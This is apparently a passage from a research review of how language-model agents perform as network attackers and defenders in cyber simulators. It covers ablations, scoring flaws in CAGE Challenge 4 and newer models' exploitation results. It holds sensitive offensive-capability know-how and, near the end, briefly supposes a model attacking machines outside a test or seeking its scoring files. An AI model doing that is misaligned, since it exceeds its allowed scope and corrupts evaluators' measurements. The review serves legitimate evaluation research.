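Incalmo differs from a shell in at least three ways. Its actions are larger, experts wrote the code behind them, and it keeps track of what the attacker has found. The gap between 3 and 37 alone therefore doesn't show that Sonnet 4 could plan an attack but not execute one. Singer and colleagues partly separated the effects of the three differences by running ablations, which are tests with one part removed or replaced.

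| System | What the planning model chooses or writes | What carries it out | Can the planner query the database and attack graph? | Networks with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertPromptShell, larger models | Shell commands | The shell | No | 2 of 10 |
| Incalmo without high-level tasks | 19 small ready-made actions | Expert code | Yes | 0 of 10, with all ten models |
| Incalmo with language-model task agents | Five high-level tasks | Sonnet 3.5, writing commands | Yes | 0 of 3 |
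| Incalmo without the planner's queries | Five high-level tasks | Expert code | No | 1 to 5 fewer than full Incalmo |
| Full Incalmo | Five high-level tasks | Expert code | Yes | 6 to 9 of 10, depending on the model |

The version without high-level tasks comes closest to testing the size of the actions alone. The model chose from 19 ready-made actions, such as reading a file or exploiting Struts, which matched those that Incalmo's programs use. It could still query the database and the attack graph, and it never had to write a shell command. Even so, none of the ten models succeeded on any of the ten networks.

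Working commands were not enough, because these models also had trouble combining small steps into a longer operation, even when each step was available from a list. Singer and colleagues don't describe how these runs failed, and the 19 actions they chose may have been awkward to use. The shell-based system did slightly better on the same networks, perhaps because a model with a shell can improvise when the obvious step doesn't work.

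Expert code was important too. In another test, Singer and colleagues kept the five tasks but had Sonnet 3.5 write the commands for each, with a limit of ten interactions per task. The system failed on all three networks they tried when they replaced all five expert programs, but succeeded on all three when they replaced only the program for moving between machines. They report similar results for Sonnet 4.

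Small error rates add up over a long attack, which may explain why the models could handle one kind of task but not all five. Attacks in MHBench involve between 5 and 104 tasks. If an agent completes each task with probability $q$, independently and without retries, it completes $n$ tasks in a row with probability $q^n$:

| Success rate per task | 5 tasks | 104 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 0.5% |
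| 99% | 95% | 35% |

An agent can fail more often in an actual attack and still succeed, because capturing one asset counts as success and it can retry failed tasks. But it has to notice that a task failed, and models did not always read their output correctly, as the Sonnet 3.5 excerpt shows.

Letting the planner query the database and the attack graph helped less than the other two parts did. Without these queries, the models succeeded on one to five fewer networks out of ten. This probably understates the value of the database and graph themselves, because the task programs still used both. One of the paper's examples compares GPT-4o mini without the queries (three networks) to the larger GPT-4o with them (eight), so some of the gap may come from the difference between the models.

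The score fell to zero when Singer and colleagues broke the high-level tasks into small actions, and also when they replaced all the expert programs with a language model. These models needed both high-level tasks and reliable code to carry them out, so it would be a mistake to divide the credit between the two by percentage.

Planning and execution seem to be partly separable, since the same model did far better once other software handled the execution. But the task programs also do some of the planning. The program for copying data out, for example, finds the route back to the attacker by itself. The experiment shows that these models could direct an attack after experts had turned the steps into working programs.

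The experts also knew roughly what the attacks would involve. In a June 2025 account, Anthropic says that some of Incalmo's tools were built with the test scenarios in mind, and that an attacker would need new tools to threaten real networks. Incalmo's high score therefore depends partly on its exploits matching the vulnerabilities in the test scenarios, much as a NASim agent can win only if its list contains exploits that work in the scenario.

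Some planning problems remained. The three networks where Incalmo failed required a scan from outside to find a vulnerable web server and then another from inside to find a vulnerable database server. The models did not seem to understand that scanning from a different place can give different results. On other networks, the planner sometimes stopped after capturing one asset, although it could have found more paths in the attack graph.

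### Small models with large actions

Smaller models using Incalmo succeeded on 9 of the 10 networks, while larger models using ExpertPromptShell succeeded on 2. The smaller models captured every critical asset on five networks, and the larger ones did so on none. On the Equifax network, Sonnet 4 with a shell got a single file. Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller and older model, used Incalmo to take the data from every database (the paper reports 25 databases in this comparison but 48 elsewhere).

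Haiku's planning was not especially good. In one run on a different network, it infected all 15 external web servers twice, wasting 35 minutes, before it moved on to the databases. The delay was tolerable because the run had a 75-minute limit and no defender was watching.

Singer and colleagues conclude that Incalmo's abstractions mattered more than the size of the model. If high-level actions let a small model do nearly as well as a big one, a gym built from such actions may show little difference between two models that would perform very differently at a command line. It may also miss improvements in the skills that the actions replace.

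### Newer models on the same networks

The 3-of-40 result is now mainly of historical interest because it describes a model from 2025. The starting point was even lower in Anthropic's June 2025 account. Without Incalmo, only one of the six models, Sonnet 3.5, got anything, and that was one file from one of the ten networks. With Incalmo, the models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four.

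Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, describes tests on nine networks from the Carnegie Mellon project, this time without Incalmo. The models had a shell on Kali Linux, a version of Linux with standard penetration-testing tools. On four of the networks, at least one model captured a critical asset, and on the other five none did. Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat earlier Claude models on almost every measure. It also captured assets on a type of network where no earlier model had succeeded with a shell alone, which had 30 machines, including 15 vulnerable web servers.

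In Anthropic's excerpts from the Equifax network, the newer model, Sonnet 4.5, did much of the work that "exploit host" covers. It scanned the target in about two minutes. It then recognised the Struts application, recalled the relevant flaw without looking it up, and wrote a working exploit, which Sonnet 4 had failed to do in the earlier run. Finally, it found SSH keys on the web server and used them to reach the databases.

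It did not solve every problem that Singer and colleagues had identified. To reach the databases, it sent each command through the Struts exploit, a technique they had called brittle. It succeeded in two of five attempts. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in five attempts, so it would usually be counted as successful under the measure that gives Incalmo its score of 37 out of 40.

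Anthropic's accounts differ on how much data Sonnet 4.5 took. The excerpts list "2+ database files", but Anthropic says in a January 2026 post that the model could take all of the simulated personal information. The two accounts could describe different attempts. Security researcher Bruce Schneier quotes the post in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) and comments that models are improving at this faster than he expected.

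The execution gap had therefore narrowed by late 2025 but was still wide. Models with a plain shell had gone from capturing one file on one network to capturing critical assets on four networks out of nine. Older and weaker models had already reached nine out of ten with Incalmo's help. The Equifax network may also be one of the easier ones for a language model, because the 2017 flaw is well documented and models have probably seen descriptions of it in training.

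In February 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model solved all five of its network challenges, each involving several machines. The model had standard tools and could manage several terminal sessions at once, which makes it easier to keep one connection open while working in another. But these challenges are smaller than the Carnegie Mellon networks, and the model had 30 attempts at each. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would have about a 96% chance of solving a challenge at least once in 30 attempts.

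The UK's AI Security Institute built a harder test, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, again without active defenders, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Sonnet 4.5 is now a year old, and a current model with a shell would probably capture assets on more than four of the nine Carnegie Mellon networks. It is difficult to estimate how many more from results on different networks.

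## How simulators handle observation, time and scoring

Besides deciding which exploits work, a simulator's designers choose what an agent sees after each step, how long an action takes, what the network's ordinary users do in the meantime, and how points are awarded. These choices matter most for defenders, who spend much of their time working out whether an alert deserves a response.

### What a defender sees

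After every step, CybORG returns a structured record. In CAGE Challenge's *Taking an Action*, a tutorial for competitors, the record for an agent that did nothing contains the name of the action and a success flag. The flag can be true, false, unknown, or "in progress" for an action that needs more steps. A wrapper then usually converts the record into a fixed row of numbers. In some gyms, the row has only one bit per machine, showing whether the defender has detected a compromise.

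On a real network, a defender has to piece together what is happening from logs, alerts and monitoring tools, which can be late, incomplete or wrong. An alert about an odd login may come from an attacker, an administrator working from home or a badly written detection rule. There is also too much data for anyone to examine in full. Hicks and colleagues point out that a single workstation's disk may hold a terabyte.

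Participants in their workshop complained about "magic" observations, which designers copy straight from the simulator's stored state, such as a field that shows whether a machine is compromised. No monitoring tool can report that reliably, so a policy that depends on the field loses its main input outside the simulator. Designers can also err by giving the agent less information than a human analyst would have. Hicks and colleagues recommend building observations from the output of real detection tools, as the simulator Cyberwheel does. In CYST, the simulator behind the AICA challenge, agents interact with the network only through messages, which carry neither state information nor rewards.

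Observations in CAGE Challenge 4 are neatly formatted but give poor evidence of which machines are compromised. An alert appears only on the step when the event happens, so some entrants gave their agents a memory that keeps a machine flagged until the agent cleans it. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026), an audit of the challenge, compared flags of this kind with the simulator's true state. Against the standard attacker, the red agent was present on a flagged machine only 28.5% of the time, compared with about 21% for all the machines the blue agents defend. The flags also missed almost half of the compromised machines.

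How often a defender restores the right machine depends on how "right" is defined. For KEEP, one of the best-known defenders, 45.6% of Restore actions hit a machine that the red agent actually controlled, while about 71.6% hit a machine with an outstanding alert. Rice and colleagues note that another paper reports this kind of precision for KEEP without stating what it counted as correct.

### Turns, durations and thinking time

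In most gyms, time advances in turns, and the simulator applies the agents' actions one after another. On a real network, attackers, users and defenders act at once. Defensive work can take seconds, minutes or longer, and jobs can overlap. Hicks and colleagues cite research showing that turn-taking affects what agents learn, and they recommend testing how sensitive a policy is to the order of turns.

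The length of a step also affects the agent's goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ of its value. Those 100 steps last less than two minutes if each represents one second, but almost 17 hours if each represents ten minutes. When some steps stand for seconds and others for minutes, the agent discounts the same delay by different amounts at different points in an episode. The agent also can't learn about harm that comes after the episode resets, and some attackers stay in a network for months before doing anything harmful.

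CAGE Challenge 4 improves on the second challenge by giving actions durations. Restore takes five steps, Remove takes three, and analysing a machine or setting up a decoy takes two. A red agent's exploit takes four steps. According to TTCP's documentation, agents must wait for an action to finish and cannot cancel it.

However, these actions occupy the agent as well as the computer for their full duration. A blue agent restoring one computer cannot act on any other computer in its part of the network for five steps. A human analyst could start a reinstall and investigate another computer while it runs.

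Taking turns also means that the defender's thinking time doesn't affect its score, because the simulator waits for every agent. Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, connected language models to CAGE Challenge 4. Their experiments took an average of 45.2 seconds with five trained policies and 4,704.6 seconds with five copies of GPT-4o-mini, the fastest language model tested. On a live network, the attacker would keep working while the model wrote its answer. This might not matter much for GPT-4o-mini, which averaged only a second or two per decision, but slower models that reason at length could fall behind a fast attack.

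### Simulated users and what the reward counts

CAGE Challenge 4 has one type of green agent, a simulated user that runs on every machine. According to CAGE Challenge's *Agents*, most of the reward comes from how the blue agents' behaviour affects these users when red agents are present. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024) describes the users as accessing services such as databases and file servers at random. They also trigger false alerts with a fixed probability.

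Even crude simulated users are much better than none. Hicks and colleagues warn that without them, a blue agent may learn a defence that badly disrupts normal traffic. For example, blocking every connection between two departments could score well if the simulation has no users in either.

Real users have routines, so the false alarms they cause often follow patterns. A backup may set off the same alert every night, and an administrator's script may log in to fifty machines every Monday. A good defender learns to recognise these patterns. If false alerts are random, there are no patterns to learn, and a simple rule can look better than it is. For example, one of the hand-written defenders in the audit restores any machine on its second alert. In an office with a nightly backup like this, it would wipe the backup server every other night. Hicks and colleagues suggest basing simulated users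 on real logs or on statistical models of network activity.

The blue team loses points when users lose work or cannot reach a service, and when a red agent completes an Impact action. Castro and colleagues object to this scoring because real attackers often compromise systems without affecting availability. The blue team would lose very few points if an intruder quietly copied a database, as in the Equifax breach. Hicks and colleagues therefore advise researchers to look beyond the average reward and report which machines were attacked, how often and in what way.

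### How CAGE Challenge 4 drops actions and charges for them

Rice and colleagues at the Rochester Institute of Technology set out to measure how much a human supervisor could help a trained defender, but they first had to work out what the score measured.

Rice and colleagues studied two defenders that other researchers use as baselines because their developers released the code and trained networks. KEEP, which uses a graph neural network, finished fifth of 14 in the competition. H-MARL Expert, which came out after the competition, divides the work among several trained sub-policies. Rice and colleagues closely reproduced the published scores of both, getting −191.34 for KEEP and −131.34 for H-MARL Expert. Both are far better than the −6,592.68 scored by a defender that does nothing.

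The audit found three features of the simulator that interact badly:

- If an agent sends an action while its previous one is still running, the simulator discards the new action. It doesn't queue the action or return an error, and its log records a Sleep. The maintainers say this is intended.
- Each Restore costs the blue team one point, which the reward tables in the documentation do not mention. The simulator charges for every Restore an agent sends, including those it discards.
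- The documented observation leaves out the busy flag, the "in progress" value that shows an agent is still occupied. It appears in CybORG's raw record, but the standard wrappers that produce rows of numbers remove it.

KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid the problem because their developers wrote code that reads the flag. To measure this check's effect, Rice and colleagues switched it off and ran each defender on the same 100 episodes of 500 steps.

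| Average per episode, standard attacker | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the busy check | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| Score without it | −286.90 | −282.41 |
| Points lost | 99.58 | 145.98 |
| Restores sent to busy agents without the check | 102.58 | 145.98 |

Almost all of the loss came from penalties for Restores that never ran. For H-MARL Expert, the simulator executed exactly the same actions at every step of all 100 episodes with or without the check, yet the check more than doubled the penalty. Without their checks, the two defenders would be 4.49 points apart instead of 50.89.

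The penalty for restoring machines also has a large effect when the checks are on. KEEP sends about 77 Restores per episode, and the penalty for them makes up 41.4% of its loss, compared with 27.3% for H-MARL Expert. Some penalty is reasonable because restoring a machine takes it offline, but it accounts for 40.3 of the 50.89 points between the two defenders, so most of the gap reflects how often each one restores machines. Someone comparing the scores would probably attribute the gap to how well each defender stops the attacker.

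Dropped actions can also weaken the defence itself when the instructions come from outside the policy. Rice and colleagues tested a scripted supervisor that sees the true state and orders a Restore when a machine is compromised. They used a harsher attacker that focuses on disrupting services. When the supervisor sent orders immediately, only 60.5% took effect with KEEP and 35.8% with H-MARL Expert. When it waited until the agent was free, the score improved by 172.7 points with KEEP and 316.3 with H-MARL Expert, and the charge explained only a small part of either gain.

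This misled the researchers. In their first results, H-MARL Expert appeared much harder to supervise than KEEP, but most of that difference disappeared once the supervisor waited for idle agents.

### How much of a score is chance

Both defenders draw each action at random from the probabilities their trained neural networks assign. The official evaluation script fixes the random seed for the simulated network but not for these draws, so running the same defender twice gives different scores.

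Rice and colleagues ran KEEP on the same 100 episodes with four different seeds for the policy. Scores for the same episode had a standard deviation of 59.39 points across seeds. Differences in difficulty between episodes had a standard deviation of only 21.03. The share of the variance due to the policy's own draws is therefore

$$\frac{59.39^2}{59.39^2 + 21.03^2} \approx 88.9\%.$$

This includes the later effects of each draw, since a different early choice can change everything the red and green agents do afterwards. The estimate is rough, with an interval of 71.6% to 99.8%, and a few extreme episodes strongly influence it. Without the five most variable episodes, the share falls to 72.0%.

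KEEP's average score over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, and two runs of the same policy differed by as much as 14.9 points. An average over 100 episodes is precise enough to separate KEEP from H-MARL Expert, but the top two entries in the competition were only 4.65 points apart. If their scores vary as much as KEEP's, it is impossible to tell from the leaderboard which was better. Castro and colleagues ran only two episodes per experiment. If their scores varied as much as KEEP's, the standard error of a two-episode average would be about 45 points.

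When KEEP always picks its most probable action instead of sampling one, its score drops to −552.22. The score also varies between training runs. Rice and colleagues repaired some faults in KEEP's training program and retrained KEEP three times, and the final scores ranged from −316.72 to −189.97. The published score therefore describes one trained copy, and another copy trained the same way could do much worse.

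### Why this matters for a language model

Suppose a language model receives only the documented observation, converted into text, and must choose an action at every step. It orders a Restore on the receptionist's PC. The next observation doesn't show that the Restore is still running, so the model may order another. If it repeats the order until the Restore finishes, the simulator discards four of the five orders but deducts five points for the one Restore. An agent that did this for a whole 500-step episode would complete 100 Restores and lose 500 points, more than twice KEEP's total loss.

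Real networks have no counterpart to this. An administration tool might show that a reinstall is in progress, reject the second request or queue it, and a reinstall that never happened causes no downtime. A language model could lose these points even if it chose perfectly which machines to restore.

The model could avoid the penalty by counting steps if its prompt includes each action's duration and a record of when the last one began. Unlike a trained policy, it has had no practice episodes from which to learn the rule.

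In Castro and colleagues' experiments, the wrapper passed the "in progress" status to the model, but to keep the agent active, they left Sleep out of the list of actions in the prompt. They grouped the 499 decisions that OpenAI's o3-mini made in one episode by the reasons it gave. In one group of 101, the typical decision was to analyse a machine while a decoy was still being set up. Rice and colleagues point out that the simulator would discard any such order sent to a busy agent. Castro and colleagues suggest that adding Sleep could improve performance.

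These discarded orders probably did not lower the score much, because an analysis carries no penalty, the agent could not have done anything else on those steps, and the model avoided Restore. They are a larger problem for interpreting the model's behaviour, because a count of the actions it requested would include many that never happened.

The same rule applies to attackers, but without the penalty. A language model playing the red agent would lose any action it sent before a four-step exploit finished. Rice and colleagues did not measure the effect on attackers, but they note that *No One Architecture Fits All*, which tests language-model attackers in this challenge, does not say whether its agents check if they are busy.

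Rice and colleagues also did not run a language model, or any agent built on the documented observation alone. The losses of 99.58 and 145.98 points come from removing a check that two learned defenders normally have, so they don't predict what a language model would lose. All the results come from CAGE Challenge 4. The problem cannot arise in the second challenge, because actions there finish in one step. Rice and colleagues make no claim about simulators that do not share CybORG's controller, the part of the code that accepts or discards actions.

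They propose that the simulator reject actions sent to a busy agent and return an error, include the busy flag in the documented observation, and deduct points only for Restores it accepts. In the meantime, developers can wait until the agent is free before requesting a decision, as KEEP's code does.

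## Language-model agents tested in abstract simulators

Researchers have tested language models as attackers and as defenders in most of the simulators described above. The results range from complete success to scores below random choice. Some of that spread comes from differences between models, and some from the text interface each study puts between the model and the gym.

### How a wrapper turns a gym into text

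Besides turning observations into text and replies into actions, a wrapper has to tell the model which actions it can take.

Castro and colleagues wrote a wrapper for CAGE Challenge 4 that describes each step to the model in text. The text gives the agent's name, the mission phase, the agent's last action and its status, coded messages from the other blue agents, and a list of suspicious events, which might include an odd connection from the receptionist's PC to a server. The model replies in a fixed format with an action and a reason. For example, it might choose to remove malicious processes from that PC and give the connection as the reason.

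The prompt also has to explain what the actions mean. The Remove action deletes malicious processes, but before Castro and colleagues defined it in the prompt, the model treated it as disconnecting a machine from the network.

*DefenderBench* (Zhang, Côté et al., 2025), a set of security tests for language models, turns CyberBattleSim into a text game in which the model plays the attacker. The model receives a JSON (a text format for structured data) description of the machines it has discovered so far. It then writes one of the simulator's three attacker actions as a command, with details such as the machine to attack.

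In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) prompt the model twice per step, first to analyse the state and the possible actions, and then to pick one action and write it as JSON. Their simulator is NetSecGame, from the Czech Technical University in Prague.

Wrappers differ in how much history they include in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues include every earlier action and its result, while Ondřej and colleagues include the last ten. Castro and colleagues include only the last action and its status, to reduce the cost of long prompts. This is a handicap in CAGE Challenge 4, where each alert appears only once. If two machines raise alerts at once and the model deals with one of them, its next prompt may not mention the other.

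Language models also write replies that the gym can't use. Castro and colleagues log such a reply as invalid and make the agent sleep for that step. *DefenderBench* returns text feedback on each action, so the model can try to correct itself. *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025) uses pattern matching and semantic similarity to match the model's free-text advice to a gym action, so a vaguely worded answer can still count as a legal move.

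The same mistake can therefore affect the score differently. In CAGE Challenge 4, a blue agent often loses little by sleeping, and the trained KEEP policy frequently chooses to. An attacker limited to 100 steps has more to lose by wasting one.

### Defenders in CAGE Challenge 4

Castro and colleagues compared a team of five GPT-4o-mini agents with a team of five KEEP policies they had trained. Both teams faced several red agents, including a noisy one, a stealthy one and one that concentrates on Impact actions. Across these attackers, the trained team's average score was −493 and the language-model team's was −2,547, where closer to zero is better. Against the attacker that concentrates on Impact, the language-model team scored worse than no defence.

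The gap is too large to be explained by having only two episodes per experiment, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini was five times worse at defending a network. KEEP had trained on the reward, while Castro and colleagues left the reward and any mention of a game or simulation out of the prompt to see how a model reasons about a realistic incident. They also told the model that Restore and traffic blocking disrupt users, and suspect that this made it less likely to use them.

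The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. In a preliminary test with one language-model agent alongside four standard defenders, Castro and colleagues tried plain instructions, instructions with examples, and a prompt that gave the model the role of a cybersecurity expert.

| Model | Plain instructions | With examples | With an expert role |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −4,620 | −4,349.5 | −4,307 |
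| GPT-4o-mini | −2,888 | −3,219 | −3,810 |
| o1-mini | −3,890.5 | −3,243.5 | −3,022 |

The main experiments used the expert role with examples. This prompt was the best option for two of the models and the worst for GPT-4o-mini, the model that later faced KEEP. With so few episodes, some of these differences may be due to chance, but a gap of 922 points between two prompts for the same model is large.

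Castro and colleagues picked GPT-4o-mini for the full team because it was faster, although o3-mini scored best when a single language-model agent worked with four trained ones. Both models are now old, so the score of −2,547 is weak evidence of how a current model would do.

### Attackers in CyberBattleSim

Zhang and colleagues ran each model five times on two networks that come with CyberBattleSim. One is a chain of 12 machines with a regular pattern, and the other, ToyCTF, is less regular. The score is the share of machines the attacker controls at the end of a run, which is limited to 100 steps. For comparison, they included an agent that picks actions at random.

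| Agent | Chain network | ToyCTF |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.4% | 22.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| o3 | 83.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 56.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 100% | 76.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 100% |

These percentages include the one machine the attacker controls from the start, so a model that captures no others still scores 8.3% on the chain. The ToyCTF scores are consistent with a network of six machines, so 16.7% there probably means the model captured no others in any run.

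Ten of the 21 models did worse than random choice on ToyCTF. Most were small or old, but the group also included o3 and o4-mini, which scored well below the older GPT-4-turbo's 46.7%. It seems unlikely that o3 is worse than random choice at planning an attack. Problems with the reply format, repeated actions or refusals could all produce such a score, but Zhang and colleagues don't say which of these happened. They do show that a small change to the prompt can raise or lower scores. Asking models to think step by step before each action raised GPT-4o's average over the two networks from 56.3% to 73.3% but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's from 61.1% to 44.5%.

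Agents with perfect scores can also differ in how many steps they need. On the chain, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored 100%, but Llama needed an average of 26.5 steps and Claude needed 50.2. On ToyCTF, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 75 steps on average, so a somewhat lower step limit would have kept it from a perfect score.

### Changing the addresses in NetSecGame

NetSecGame works much like the other simulators. Its developers' announcement, Stratosphere Laboratory's *NetSecGame*, says it is a simulation rather than a range built on virtual machines because simulation is faster.

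Ondřej and colleagues used it to ask a narrow question: what happens to an attacker if the network stays the same but every machine gets a new address? The attacker starts on a random office machine, has to reach the server segment, find the right data and copy it to a server on the internet. It has five kinds of action, which are scanning a network, finding services, finding data, exploiting a service and copying data out. With 11 hosts, 4 networks, 13 services and 5 data items, the full list has

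$$11 \times 4 + 2 \times 11^2 + 11 \times 13 + 11^2 \times 5 = 1{,}034$$

entries, although only those that involve machines and data the attacker has already discovered are available at any one time.

The trained agents practised on five versions of the network and then faced a sixth with new addresses. Those that relied on particular addresses did much worse on the new version, even though the attack they needed was the same. An agent that replaced addresses with descriptions, such as "a host with SSH open", did better. The language-model agents, built on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, had the highest success rate on the sixth version. Ondřej and colleagues caution that the agents worked under different assumptions and that the language models needed far more computation per decision. The language models also got stuck in loops, repeating actions or sending invalid ones.

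A language model can infer that 10.7.43.5 and 192.168.1.5 may play the same role, while a policy trained on raw addresses has to learn this. But changing the addresses may still have affected the gpt-oss-120b agent. While collecting training data for another agent, Ondřej and colleagues counted the useful actions gpt-oss-120b took in the episodes it won. Their totals work out to about 9 useful actions per win on one version of the network and 19 on another that differs only in its addresses.

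According to *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation*, an earlier NetSecGame study by Rigaki and colleagues found that untrained language models matched or beat reinforcement-learning agents in most scenarios. The CAGE Challenge 4 result was nearly the opposite, and differences between the simulators may explain much of the contrast. NetSecGame shows the attacker a list of everything it has discovered so far at every step, and the goal is easy to put into words. In CAGE Challenge 4, the defender gets alerts that disappear and a reward that depends on details the model is never shown.

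### Language models paired with trained policies

The red-teaming paper tested open language models as attackers against the H-MARL Expert defenders in CAGE Challenge 4. The attacker chose from ten actions: four for reconnaissance, an exploit, a privilege escalation, two that damage services, Withdraw and Sleep. Each agent played 200 episodes of up to 500 steps. An episode counted as a success if the attacker captured at least one machine beyond its starting point.

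Language models did poorly on their own, and only six captured anything. The best, QwQ-32B, succeeded in 30% of episodes, followed by DeepSeek-R1-14B with 13%. In the Qwen3 family, the two smallest models succeeded a few times, while those with four billion parameters or more explored the network but never tried an exploit.

The models failed in different ways. QwQ-32B was mostly passive, making only 266 attack attempts in 200 episodes. Foundation-Sec-8B, a model specialised in security, made 21,746 attempts but succeeded in 6.5% of episodes. Some of those attempts may never have run, because this simulator discards actions sent to a busy agent.

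The researchers then combined a language model with a trained policy. Every 20 steps, or after a failed action, the language model sets an intent, including a kind of action and a target. The trained policy picks the action at each step and earns extra reward for following the intent. With this arrangement, Qwen3-1.7B's success rate rose from 1% to 100% (all 200 episodes), and Foundation-Sec-8B's rose to 94%.

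The improvement cannot be credited to the language model alone. The policy trained for at least 20,000 episodes, and a filter kept it from wasting steps on actions that had no valid target. Without a language model, the policy had a 0% success rate because it learned to repeat one reconnaissance action almost all the time. But the researchers had designed the reward for the combined system and did not adjust it for this test. The policy alone might have done much better with a suitable reward.

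Other work uses the language model as an adviser to a trained defender. In *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*, the advice narrows the defender's choices in CAGE Challenge 2 and is used in its training. *Ask the Expert* (2026) queries Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite once every ten training rounds, checks the reply, and gives the defender a small bonus of 0.01 when it follows the advice. Scores from such systems mostly measure how well the trained policy performs with some help, so they are a poor guide to what the language model could do by itself.

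### A model that writes the attacking program

In *Proving the Utility of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Simulations*, from August 2026, the language model receives the configuration file for a NASim network and writes a Python program to attack it, instead of choosing actions one at a time. The researchers obtained three programs this way from a model they don't name. One scans methodically, one follows the stages of a typical intrusion, and one goes straight for the sensitive machines.

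They ran each program 1,000 times on each of six networks, five of which were created by a language model. The program that follows the stages of an intrusion reported a compromise in 5,667 of 6,000 runs, or 94.5%. It succeeded every time on five networks and in 66.7% of runs on the other. The other two programs succeeded in 80.0% and 80.9% of runs. The baseline, a conventional Q-learning agent, succeeded on two of the six networks, with a single outcome recorded for each network.

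This task is much easier than playing NASim. The configuration file lists every machine, service, firewall rule and exploit, so the model starts with the complete map that a NASim agent has to discover. The best program also starts from machines the attacker already controls.

More importantly, the researchers prompted the model to write code that both emulates the network and prints whether the attacker compromised it, and the paper describes no separate check of that result in NASim. In the first generated network, whose file the paper prints, no agent could reach NASim's usual goal of root access on every sensitive machine under NASim's rules. One of the two sensitive machines runs Linux, but both exploits in the file give only user access, and the only privilege escalation works only on Windows. The Q-learning agent failed on this network, while the best program reported a compromise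 in all 1,000 runs. If the researchers used the file as printed, the program presumably counted something easier as a compromise, such as user access or a single captured machine.

The paper also reports that the programs were 25,000 to 50,000 times as fast as reinforcement learning, but this compares the time to train the Q-learning agent with the time to run a finished program. The researchers acknowledge that their tests mainly check whether the code runs and whether targets are reachable in the modelled network. The result is reasonable evidence that a language model can read a network description and write a program that searches it for attack paths. The 94.5% is not comparable to the scores of agents that had to explore.

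### MITRE's simulated terminal

*OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025), from MITRE, sets out a method for judging how much language models could help with offensive cyber operations. It includes a multiple-choice test of attack knowledge, in which DeepSeek-R1 answered over 90% of the questions correctly. In a separate test, models act as attackers inside CyberLayer, MITRE's own simulator, where the Llama and Mixtral families did markedly better than earlier models.

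CyberLayer may belong with the few entries in the earlier table whose machines are data but whose agents write their own commands. Marissa Dotter says in Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* that CyberLayer's designers wanted it to be indistinguishable from a real terminal. A simulator like that would test whether a model can write commands.

### From a simulator score to real ability

Suppose a language model wins most of its games as an attacker in a simulator with a fixed list of actions. To conclude that it could attack a similar real network, one has to assume that:

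1. the model chose well from the list;
2. it could carry out each listed action itself;
3. a real network would respond as the simulated one did; and
4. no important option lies outside the list.

The strength of the evidence that the model chose well varies by study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result on ToyCTF is good evidence, because the model had to discover the network as it went and an agent choosing at random captured little. However, Microsoft published CyberBattleSim in 2021, so models may have seen its example networks in training. The evidence is weaker when a trained policy picks the individual actions, and weaker still when the attacking program scores its own performance.

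Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. A defender that avoids Restore because the prompt calls it disruptive may be making a sensible choice for a real office and still lose points. Castro and colleagues found that the model sometimes attributed coded messages in CAGE Challenge 4 to the wrong agent, an error that a clearer wrapper might have prevented.

The assumption that abstract simulators test least is that the model could carry out the actions itself. When a model in *DefenderBench* selects a remote exploit, it doesn't have to find, configure or debug one. In the Incalmo experiments, a model given ready-made tasks did far better than the same model given a shell.

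This gap has been shrinking. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, finds that AI systems as of April 2026 make offensive capabilities much more widely available than 2025 language models did, even to people without expertise. In RAND's earlier study, AI assistance gave people no statistically significant advantage, and they almost never solved the harder challenges. A simulator score probably overstates a recent model's abilities less than it did a 2025 model's, but the simulator can't show by how much.

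The model has little effect on whether a real network would respond in the same way as the simulator. For example, retrying a failed exploit works better in many simulators than it would against a patched machine. The red-teaming researchers say they have not tested how their results carry over to real systems.

A policy trained in a simulator learns that simulator's rules, even where they are unrealistic. A language model may instead act on prior information about real computers and networks, and lose points wherever the simulator differs. An unrealistic simulator can therefore understate the ability of a model whose information about real networks is accurate.

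The H-MARL Expert defenders restore a machine when they detect malicious files on it. An attacker with a shell could try to delete those files, give them harmless names or avoid writing any. The simulator's list of ten actions includes no actions like these, so an attacker in the simulator cannot get credit for thinking of them.

Defenders run into the same limit. In one episode, 93 of o3-mini's 499 decisions fell into a group where attempts to set up a decoy or analyse a machine had failed. The model typically responded by choosing Analyse to look for a configuration problem or malicious activity that explained the failure. An administrator would read the error message or check the settings. Analyse looks for signs of an attacker, but it seems to have been the closest available action to diagnosing the failure.

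Because of the list, testers also can't see some behaviour that might worry them. In NetSecGame, an attacker can act only on machines it has discovered inside the game. A model with a shell might attack a computer that the test was not meant to include, or look for the files that determine its score. In the simulator, a model that would do these things can get the same results as one that would not.

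### Why the error runs both ways

A simulator score overstates a model's ability if the model can't carry out the simulator's listed actions itself, and understates it if the model could have succeeded by doing something outside the list. Both can be true of the same model, so marking down every simulator score would not fix the problem.

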